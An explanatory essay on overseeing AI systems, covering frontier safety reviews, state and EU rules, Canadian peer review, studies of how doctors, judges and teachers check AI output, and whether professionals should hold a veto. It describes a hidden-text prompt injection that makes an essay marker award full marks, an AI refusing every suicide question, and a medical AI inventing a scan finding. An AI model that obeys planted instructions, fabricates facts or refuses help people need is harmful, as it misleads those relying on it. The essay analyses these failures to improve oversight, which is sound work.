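Large AI developers now put more weight on internal controls and outside auditors. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of its board of directors make sure that managers fix the problems. Unlike Google's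 council, directors can give managers orders. But the accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply.

### Who tests the most advanced models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their developers test them first, and government institutes and nonprofit groups also test some of them. The testers look for extreme dangers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, as well as the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. It also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment.

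METR, a research nonprofit, has done some of the best-known outside reviews. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

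METR got much closer access for its next assessment, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

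An NHS safety officer who thought a hospital had misjudged a risk could withhold her approval, but METR can publish its disagreement, subject to the company's redactions, and the company then decides. Mother Jones contrasts METR's position with that of bank examiners, whose independence is much better protected. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying he has argued since June for the government to have the power to block model releases.

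Companies are also starting to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two firms already run a joint business group. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Clinicians who approve their own hospital's software have a similar conflict of interest.

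Domain experts contribute to safety tests. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises Anthropic's advice to pair specialists in measurement with people who know the subject. For example, a model that refuses to answer any question about suicide would do well in a test that counts refusals, but it would leave people who need help without it. A crisis counsellor would notice this at once and might well be able to rewrite the test, but the developer still decides what score is good enough.

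### What the state laws add

California's governor vetoed a much stronger bill in 2024. The state's current law, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), takes what an analysis for the California State Assembly called a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessment of such risks from using their models internally.

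New York and Illinois have followed the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, Illinois will also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have a yearly audit by an outside firm. According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and checks whether the developer has complied with its own framework. A developer whose framework promised too little could therefore pass the audit. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

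None of the three laws requires developers to get state permission before releasing a model. All three focus on the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026). A model could comply with all three and still be very bad at marking essays or summarising a witness's evidence. Limiting the laws to severe harms is sensible as long as somebody else checks for those faults.

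### Europe's rules for schools and courts

The European Union's AI Act classes some systems used in education and justice as high-risk. These include systems that decide admission to schools, evaluate what pupils have learned, or monitor exams for cheating, and systems that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law. The maker must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, document how the system works, keep it accurate and secure, and design it so that people can oversee it.

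In the EU, the maker of a high-risk AI system for education or the courts assesses the system itself, without independent approval. It signs a declaration that the system meets the requirements, attaches the CE mark used for European products and enters the system in a public EU database. Software that reads medical scans usually needs an outside certifier because medical device law requires one. A maker can avoid the high-risk category if it documents that its system does only a narrow or preparatory task.

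The Act doesn't require any teacher or judge to agree. Before a state school first uses a high-risk system, it must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and notify the authorities of the result, but it doesn't have to wait for their approval. Ljungholm (2026) wants to extend this duty to all high-risk commercial deployments. He also argues that enforcement authorities lack the technical training and resources to check how complex algorithms work, a serious weakness in a system that relies on checks after sale. His two main cases support him, because both systems had been in use for years before they were stopped in 2020. A Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, and Britain's Home Office dropped a tool for sorting visa applications after campaigners took it to court.

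Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that these duties would have applied from August 2026 without the postponement. Until December 2027, a European school can buy essay-marking software that has gone through none of these steps, although data protection law already applies to the pupils' work.

### Canada's peer review

Canada uses a process between advice and approval for systems that make or support decisions by federal departments, such as who receives a benefit. The department first fills in a questionnaire that rates the system's likely impact from level 1 to level 4. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires at least one outside expert to review the system before launch at levels 2 and 3, and at least two at level 4.

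The department chooses the reviewers, who need about five years' relevant experience and must declare any conflict of interest. The guide suggests allowing one to three months. Reviewers check the questionnaire, look for bias and security problems, and divide their findings into minor faults and major ones that may need fixing before launch. The department can reject their recommendations, but it has to give its reasons to the senior official responsible for the program. It must publish the review or a plain summary before the system starts. It is encouraged but not required to publish its reply as well.

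This is public advice that must receive a reply. Under the 2023 text of the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the head of the department must also approve any level 3 system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve any at level 4. So the power to block a system lies with people who have to rely on the report, rather than with those who know the system best.

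Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that the earlier rule did not require departments to publish anything about a review or complete it by any particular point. People consulted at the time also wanted outside oversight to make sure that departments dealt with the risks reviewers found, which the published reviews only partly provide.

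The guide describes peer review as scrutiny by "experts in the relevant domain", but it asks only for technical and ethical expertise. A department that wanted software to assess disability claims could engage a data scientist and a privacy scholar without consulting a doctor or the staff who handle claims. The guide also allows the department to choose someone from a union or a professional association.

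### One essay marker, three reviews

Suppose a district with 20 secondary schools wants to use a company's essay-marking program for the English exam that 15-year-olds take at the end of the year. The company reports that the program's mark, out of 20, falls within two points of a teacher's mark for 92% of essays. The district asks its ethics board, a security firm and a panel of six English teachers to review the program.

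The ethics board asks whether families know that a machine is marking the exam, whether some groups of pupils get lower marks than their teachers would give them, and how a pupil can appeal. It asks for the contract, the notice to parents, and results broken down by sex, ethnicity and first language. A member finds a clause in the contract that lets the company keep the essays and train the next version of its system on them. Fifteen-year-olds write about their parents' divorces and their own illnesses in these essays, and nobody has asked them or their parents for permission. The security firm would have checked that the essays were stored safely, and the teachers would probably never have read the contract.

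The security firm asks whether pupils can trick the program, whether one pupil can access another's work, and whether the same essay gets the same mark twice. It wants access to the running program so that its testers can attack it. One tester adds a line to an essay in white letters on a white background, telling the program to award full marks. A person reading the essay sees nothing unusual, but the program follows the instruction and gives the essay 20. Utah's red team looked for the same kind of weakness in the prescription system. A frontier safety review would be unlikely to find the weakness in the marking program, because it tests the underlying model for far worse dangers and does not examine the product the school is buying.

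The teachers start from what the exam should measure, which is whether a pupil can build an argument about a novel. They want to see real scripts, including unusual ones. Two of them mark each of 200 essays without knowing the program's marks. One short, ironic essay shows a better grasp of the book than any other, and both teachers give it 17, but the program gives it 9. The program gives 16 to a long, tidy essay with no substance. Only about three essays in a hundred are like this, so the company's 92% figure doesn't reveal them. A statistician could find these differences by comparing the teachers' marks with the program's, but she would need the teachers to tell her which mark was right.

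The damage would grow with use, because pupils and teachers would soon learn what earned high marks. Real marking programs have had this fault. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built software that produced grammatical nonsense, and a commercial essay-marking program gave it high scores.

All three reviews could also miss the same problem. A teacher marking essays sometimes comes across a pupil who hints that someone at home is hurting her, and the teacher must then act. The program would mark the essay and do nothing about the hint. None of the reviewers had to ask about this, since it has nothing to do with the accuracy of the mark, the security of the system or the terms of the contract. The teachers are the most likely to think of it, but only if somebody asks them what else they do while marking.

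### The forms compared

The last row describes a role such as the NHS clinical safety officer's, or the one these English teachers would have if the district needed their approval.

| Form | Main question | Members | Timing | Power | Independence | Typical blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research ethics committee | Does the study treat its participants properly? | At least five in the US, including a non-scientist and an outsider | Before and during a study | Can refuse or suspend | Fairly strong, although the institution appoints the members | Routine use that does not count as research |
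| Company ethics board | Does the product fit general principles? | Outsiders whom the company picks | When the company asks | Advice | Weak | Uses that the company does not show it |
| Frontier safety review | Could the model help to cause a catastrophe? | The developer's staff and some outside testers | Before release and at intervals afterwards | The developer decides | Depends on access and on who pays | Ordinary mistakes in a particular job |
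| EU self-assessment for schools and courts | Does the system meet the legal requirements? | The maker's staff | Before sale, from December 2027 | The maker certifies itself, and authorities can act later | None before sale | Anything the maker has reason to overlook |
| Canadian peer review | Is the impact assessment right and the system sound? | One or more technical and ethical experts | Shortly before launch | Published advice | Moderate, since the department picks the reviewers | What front-line staff would notice |
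| Approval by domain experts | Does the system do what the field needs here? | Practitioners | Before deployment, and sometimes in use | From advice to a veto | Often weak, since the institution employs them | Security, contracts and patterns across many cases |

### In turn, together or apart

If the district's three reviews take six weeks each and run one after another, the district waits 18 weeks, and the order matters. Reading the contract takes an afternoon and double-marking 200 essays takes days, so it makes sense to read the contract first. That saves the teachers' time if the company refuses to change the clause on training data. The security test should also come before the teachers' review, because the company might deal with hidden text by stripping out all formatting. That would remove the line breaks from any poem a pupil quotes, and the teachers would have to mark everything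 again.

A single body could settle conflicts between reviewers faster. The ethics board might want the company to protect privacy by deleting every essay as soon as the program has marked it, while the teachers might want somebody to read essays that suggest a child is in danger. Separate reviews could send the company these contradictory demands, but members of a single body could agree that the program should pass the essays that raise concern to a named member of staff before deleting them.

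The disadvantage of a single body is that its other members can outvote the professionals. If the district puts two English teachers on a committee of nine, the other seven can approve the AI marker even after hearing that it gave the best essay a 9. Surgeons lose control in the same way when a hospital committee takes over their purchases. The committee may also spend too much of its time on privacy, which everyone has an opinion about, and too little on the marking, because only the two teachers have marked the scripts.

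Separate approvals protect the teachers from being outvoted, and all three reviews can run at once, so the district waits six weeks. But if each group wrongly refuses one good program in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, about 27 of every 100 good programs will fail at least one review. The extra reviews are worth these wrong refusals only if each group can find faults that the others can't. A second ethics board would wrongly refuse more programs without solving the problem of the ironic essay.

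People may check less carefully when they know that two other groups are checking. Giving each group its own written question helps, since nobody else will answer it. It also makes it easier to see when a group has gone beyond its remit, for instance if the teachers refuse the program over data terms that the ethics board has already accepted.

A large district could hold one joint meeting at the start, then let each group work separately and give its own approval. A district with three schools can't staff that, but small districts could share one ethics review and one security test, or rely on a state's, because the contract and the security flaws will be much the same for every customer. They can't borrow another district's marked essays as easily, because the exam question, books and pupils are different.

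## How well do professionals judge AI systems?

The English teachers in the imaginary district found the marking program's fault because they marked 200 essays before they saw its marks. Most professionals see an AI system's answer before they have reached their own. How much their approval means depends on how well they can judge that answer.

Checking individual outputs also takes different skills from approving a whole system. Researchers have often tested how well people, mostly doctors, catch wrong outputs. They have rarely tested how well people judge a system from its test data, although approving or vetoing its deployment depends on that judgment.

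### Doctors and wrong advice

In 2022, before most doctors had used a chatbot, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, published as *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states short case histories and chest X-rays of patients whose lungs were failing. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI they were right 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points.

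Regulators had suggested that AI models should explain their predictions so that clinicians could spot faults of this kind. About half the clinicians therefore also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that tended to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map could highlight low bone density, which is a sign of age rather than pneumonia. With explanations, the biased models still lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points. This was slightly less than without explanations, but the difference may have been due to chance.

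Experience offers some protection against bad AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Even the most experienced followed a good deal of bad advice, though the size of the fall is a poor guide to everyday practice because few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often.

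Newer studies use chatbots, which present their answers with fluent explanations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that taught them, among other things, to question a chatbot's answers. Each doctor diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who had the original advice. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

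Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

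In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so doctors who already doubted their own answer may have been readier to find support for the AI's. The AI ran on Llama-4 Scout, which is far from the strongest model available now. A better model would give fewer wrong answers, but doctors who seldom see it fail may check it less.

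Some results look more reassuring than they are because researchers count all cases, including those in which the AI was right and there was no error to catch. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimating the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples gave up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Counted the same way, Chanda's dermatologists did so in about 2% of their decisions. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors will stop a bad output needs the rate for cases where the AI is wrong, which was 35% in Chanda's study.

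### Better together, up to a point

Doctors can do better work with AI than without it, even if they sometimes follow its bad advice. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, tested this with nine general cardiologists and the records of 107 patients who might have inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one of them with help from Google's experimental medical system AMIE. Specialists who didn't know which was which found clinically significant errors in 24.3% of the unaided assessments and 13.1% of the aided ones. They found important omissions in 37.4% of the unaided assessments and 17.8% of the aided ones.

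The cardiologists could question AMIE, and they sometimes found errors this way. In one case, it described a heart muscle abnormality that was not in the scan report, then withdrew the claim when challenged. In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologists reported an invented detail that was probably clinically significant, but this figure leaves out any inventions they missed.

A doctor working with a good AI system does not reliably do better than the system alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but did not clearly beat the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments in many fields and found that people with AI outperformed people without it in 85% of studies. On average, though, the pair did slightly worse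 than whichever of the two was better alone, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*. A hospital may therefore not be able to rely on its doctors to correct the system's remaining errors, even if using AI improves the doctors' performance.

### Checking at work

Doctors who review AI drafts between appointments usually have less time to think than volunteers in an experiment, and are less aware of being studied. Biro and colleagues tested doctors in conditions closer to ordinary work. They asked 20 primary care doctors to deal with 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors (PCMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal properly with each error, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient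 messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 staff at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania. The 56 who regularly used AI to write clinical documents said they checked 70% of its drafts line by line, and those who trusted it more checked less. Yet 64% of these users had found at least one error that could have affected a patient. People tend to overstate how carefully they work, so the real rate of checking is probably lower.

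In his interview with the University of Michigan Law School, Price blames poor checking on lack of time, gaps in training, and the habit of deferring to a machine that is usually right. He wants hospitals to decide what they expect of clinicians. Explaining a result kindly to a patient is different from verifying it, and a hospital that wants clinicians to verify results has to give them time to do so. He adds that a tool meant for places without an ophthalmologist loses its purpose if an ophthalmologist has to confirm every result.

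Toro-Tobon and colleagues go further in criticizing clinician review. American and European regulators and the World Health Organization recommend it, but they took the idea from engineering, and it assumes that clinicians can reliably correct a complex system while caring for patients. The *BMJ* article argues that in practice the policy moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The experiments support the doubt about clinicians' reliability, but they don't show that review is useless, since Chanda's doctors kept 31 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted.

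Help at the right moment may improve doctors' checking of AI recommendations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing three other AI models' confidence in the recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The trial can't separate the effects of the two aids, but the traffic light marked which recommendations were suspect, so the other models helped catch the errors.

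### Judges and risk scores

Judges often ignore algorithmic recommendations, whereas researchers worry that doctors follow them too readily. In Utah, judges make the first decision about release after an arrest from a paper file, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial there that randomly determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on the defendant's age and eight facts about past offences and court appearances. Judges who didn't see the score set cash bail for about 80 of every 100 defendants for whom it would have recommended release without cash bail. Judges who saw the score did so for about 72, overriding most of its recommendations to release.

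These figures can't show whether the judges were right. Nobody knows what a defendant kept in jail would have done if released, so researchers have to estimate it. In a Wisconsin trial of the same score, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses the trial and finds that the score did not make the judges' bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, made the decisions worse.

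A better-built model might have outperformed the judges. *Man and machine* describes a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They gave too much weight to the current charge, treating low-risk people accused of serious crimes as dangerous. Research by Angelova and colleagues on 62 judges found that the quality of overrides also varied. Some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they noticed useful facts it lacked, such as violence against an adult. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

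The review finds no sign that judges rely on scores too much, and one study it covers found that the scores' influence faded over time. But high-quality studies have covered only a few tools, nearly all in the United States, and these trials did not test how well judges check an AI summary of the evidence. A judge who ignores a score because she trusts her own reading of the file may be much less suspicious of a well-written summary that she reads instead of the file.

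### Teachers and AI marks

Evidence about teachers is thinner. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) reports how teachers used an AI grading tool with their own classes. One engineering teacher compared it to a new teaching assistant who gives quick first comments, and said the teacher still made the final decisions. Pupils examined the AI's comments closely and expected their teachers to defend or correct them. The study describes how teachers felt about reviewing the AI's work, but it did not plant errors to measure how many they would catch.

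*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, not pupils' essays, and had experts score how far they agreed with the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. After seeing the AI's ratings, they revised 21% of their own where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so the AI's ratings seldom misled or helped them. The missed errors matter more for a school that wants teachers to approve AI marks. A teacher who let 56% of wrong marks through would give pupils much weaker protection than "a teacher reviews every grade" suggests.

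### When experts disagree with each other

To catch an error, reviewers need some agreement about what counts as one. HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025 to test AI models, provides unusually good data on this because several doctors judged whether the same answer met a particular criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 doctors, usually two to a case. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They passed answers 77% of the time, so two graders passing answers at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35%. The doctors agreed more often than chance would predict, but by less than the 22.5% figure alone suggests.

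Differences in how strictly doctors graded accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. Nearly all the rest depended on the particular case, or on how a particular doctor saw it. Doctors agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers but split on borderline ones. They were also more than twice as likely to disagree when the conversation left out relevant facts or used ambiguous wording. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. A hospital could therefore reduce disagreement on its AI panel by giving members fuller information, which is much easier than replacing them.

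Chinese researchers found similar results with newer models. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a group of 90 mostly junior doctors and a group of 45 mostly senior ones graded the same answers from 11 models. Each group made 82,500 yes-or-no decisions. Agreement between the groups ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on the model, where 1 means identical verdicts. It was lowest for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Many of the disputed answers were broadly sensible but omitted something important, such as when the patient should seek emergency help.

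In the same project, doctors wrote their own answers to 285 cases, and other doctors graded them against the same kind of list. On average, the answers met about 10 of the 30 criteria. Doctors who are used to writing briefly may have left out what they took for granted, but a panel could fail an AI answer for the same omissions.

Professionals also disagree when they aren't judging AI. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached the reference diagnosis about 75% of the time, and only 48% for borderline abnormalities. An AI grader agrees with the HealthBench doctors about as well as they agree with one another, so it could do much of the routine grading, but it can't show which doctor is right when they disagree.

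### Reading the test data

Unlike a doctor checking a draft, a committee approving an AI system can look at thousands of cases, compare the system's predictions with what happened, and take a week to decide. Its members could therefore do much better than the experiments on single outputs suggest. They could also do worse, because the system's faults lie in definitions and statistics that many professionals never studied.

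There is little evidence on how well professionals judge AI systems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is theoretical. A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could give clinicians, teachers or judges the validation reports for ten systems, some of which had failed in use, and count how many each person approved. They could also vary the time allowed and whether a statistician helped. Without such studies, nobody can give a reliable error rate for a hospital AI committee or an NHS safety officer.

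*From Algorithm to Bedside* suggests seven questions for clinicians to ask about an AI tool, including what decision it will change, whether researchers tested it on similar patients, how they defined the condition it predicts, and who bears the consequences when it is wrong. An experienced nurse could answer some of these better than a data scientist. But the question about definitions, which exposed the flaws in the Epic sepsis model, took a team that understood both billing codes and statistics to answer.

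Other questions require arithmetic that trained people often get wrong. Suppose the pneumonia program detects 90% of cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients, and 20 of every 1,000 patients scanned have pneumonia. It will flag 18 of those 20, along with 98 of the 980 who don't have it, so only about 16% of the flagged patients are ill. A committee member who took "90% accurate" to mean that nine in ten flags are right would approve the program for the wrong reason. *Man and machine* lists neglect of base rates, such as the share of patients who have pneumonia, among the mistakes that professional judges make in experiments. This evidence is indirect, but it is more relevant to how professionals read test data than the studies of overrides are.

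Expert panels judge test data outside AI. The FDA's advisory committees review trial results for new drugs, though the agency's staff analyse the data first and the agency need not follow the committees' advice. A committee judging an AI system from only the vendor's brochure would be doing the same task with much less help.

### What three reviewers add to one

If a single reviewer is unreliable, an institution can ask several. How much this helps depends on the voting rule and on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes.

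Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects a safe system 10% of the time and wrongly approves an unsafe one 30% of the time. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose also that reviewers err independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

A panel of three that decides by majority rejects a safe system only if at least two reviewers do. The chance that two particular reviewers reject it and the third approves is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9%. There are three such pairs, which makes 2.7%, and the chance that all three reject it is 0.1%, for a total of 2.8%. The same calculation for an unsafe system gives 18.9% plus 2.7%, so the panel wrongly approves 21.6% of unsafe systems.

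If all three members must approve, the panel approves a safe system 72.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and wrongly rejects one 27.1% of the time, the same rate as the school district's three separate reviews. It approves an unsafe system only when all three members are wrong, which happens 2.7% of the time.

If a hospital considered 100 systems, 80 of them safe, one reviewer would reject 8 safe systems and approve 6 unsafe ones. A majority of three would reject about 2 safe systems and approve about 4 unsafe ones. A unanimous panel would reject about 22 safe systems and approve at most one unsafe system on average. The majority rule improves on the single reviewer in both respects, while the unanimous rule keeps out more unsafe systems but also rejects many useful ones.

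Reviewers seldom make independent mistakes. Three radiologists from the same hospital learned from the same textbooks, use the same scanners and may have taken the same course on AI. If they weren't taught there that a program can learn to recognise a chest tube instead of a collapsed lung, all three are likely to miss that error.

Suppose that a quarter of unsafe systems have a fault of this kind, which each reviewer misses 90% of the time. The other unsafe systems have faults that the reviewers know how to look for, and each reviewer misses those only 10% of the time. A single reviewer still approves 30% of unsafe systems, but the panels do much worse than before.

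| Rule | Safe systems wrongly rejected | Unsafe systems wrongly approved, with independent mistakes | Unsafe systems wrongly approved, with a shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 21.6% | 26.4% |
| All three must approve | 27.1% | 2.7% | 18.3% |

The unanimous panel now approves nearly one unsafe system in five, though it had seemed to approve almost none. Most of the unsafe systems it approves have the fault that nobody learned to look for, so adding more radiologists with the same training would help little.

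A majority can even do worse than one person. The *EduPanel* experts missed 56% of planted errors. If each reviewer missed unsafe systems at that rate, a majority of three would approve 59% of them. Voting helps only when members are right more often than not, because it magnifies their typical tendency.

Reviewers from different fields, such as a statistician, an emergency nurse and a radiologist from another hospital, are less likely to miss the same things. It also helps if they write down their verdicts before they talk, because otherwise the first confident speaker can sway the others.

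Research on single diagnoses supports keeping opinions independent. *Five Degrees of Separation*, by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, compared ways of combining doctors and AI in four medical settings. In one arrangement, the first doctor never saw the AI's answer. If that doctor and the AI disagreed, a second doctor gave an independent opinion and the majority decided. This was the most accurate arrangement for MRI scans (87%), X-rays (89%) and endoscopy (85%). For heart tracings, doctors were most accurate when they saw the AI's advice from the start (82%). A committee assessing an AI system could similarly have one member test it on local patients before reading the vendor's results, and call in an outside reviewer if the results differ.

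## Should professionals be able to block a deployment?

If a panel with a veto wrongly rejects a safe system, it denies that system to everyone the institution serves, whereas a manager can overrule advisers who make the same mistake. Supporters of a veto therefore need to show more than that professionals have useful views on AI, since professionals could share those views as advisers.

### What people are asking for

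The most explicit argument for a binding veto comes from a dispute about weapons. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) want universities, research funders and professional communities to be able to stop military or abusive uses of AI research. The veto would apply only in circumstances set in advance, such as a breach of international law. A group would decide, the losing side could appeal, and the rules would protect people who refuse from retaliation. The closest equivalent in the professions is the NHS safety officer's sign-off.

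The American Association of University Professors takes a middle position. Its 1966 statement expects governing boards to explain their reasons when they overrule professors on teaching. Utah's commerce department defended a purely advisory role for professionals when it rejected the medical board's request.

In *Physicians must lead the vetting of AI*, Gupta (2025), a cardiologist who also develops AI systems, wants doctors to help design datasets, test for bias and monitor systems in use, but he doesn't ask for a formal power to refuse a system on a hospital's behalf. He thinks doctors shouldn't use a tool if they can't say what data trained it or how they would know when it fails. He points out that cardiologists would never use a new stent without years of testing. But cardiologists don't hold a veto over stents either, since regulators approve them, hospitals buy them, and each doctor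 decides whether to put one in a patient.

The libertarian magazine Reason would give professionals no special role. Its article *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* treats the doctors' objections mainly as an obstacle to cheap care and suggests that Utah's effort would be more likely to succeed if private companies led it.

### Four arguments for a veto

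The first argument for letting professionals block a deployment is that they know things about the work that nobody else does. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, radioactive fallout contaminated the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and government scientists had to decide how farmers should manage their sheep. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) discusses Brian Wynne's study of this case. The farmers knew how their sheep behaved and where rainwater went on the hills, and they had kept sheep for decades beside the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant. The scientists were reluctant to take their advice, although the farmers knew more than they did on some points.

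Collins and Evans call the farmers' knowledge contributory expertise, meaning that the farmers knew enough to add to the science itself. Interactional expertise is knowing enough to hold a serious conversation with specialists, but not enough to do their work. Collins and Evans argue that when two groups need to combine their knowledge, at least one must have interactional expertise in the other's field. A nurse on an AI committee therefore doesn't need to know how to build a model, but either she or the data scientist must understand the other's work well enough to discuss it.

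This account also limits who can claim a veto. Collins and Evans argue that a scientist speaking outside her speciality has no more authority than any other citizen. By that standard, a nurse who responds to sepsis alerts could claim a veto over the sepsis model, but a dermatologist at the same hospital could not. Collins and Evans also wanted the scientists in Cumbria to learn from the farmers, which is an argument for listening, and for a veto only where institutions keep failing to listen. Sir Jon Coles repeatedly warned the British government about its exam grades. A right to refuse would have stopped the grading model, but it would not have produced a better way to grade pupils.

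The second argument is that professionals are personally accountable for their work. A hospital that makes a doctor use a system and leaves her to face any lawsuit holds her responsible for something she doesn't control. But this only justifies letting her refuse to use the system herself, not letting her stop a colleague who trusts it from using it. The argument is stronger when a system bypasses the professional, as in Utah, where doctors could not opt out of having an AI renew prescriptions they had written.

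A vendor or hospital could instead accept the liability, which would remove the unfairness without giving anyone a veto. Liability may also make veto holders too cautious, because a patient harmed by a system can sue the doctor who approved it, while a patient who would have benefited from a system the doctor rejected will probably never know.

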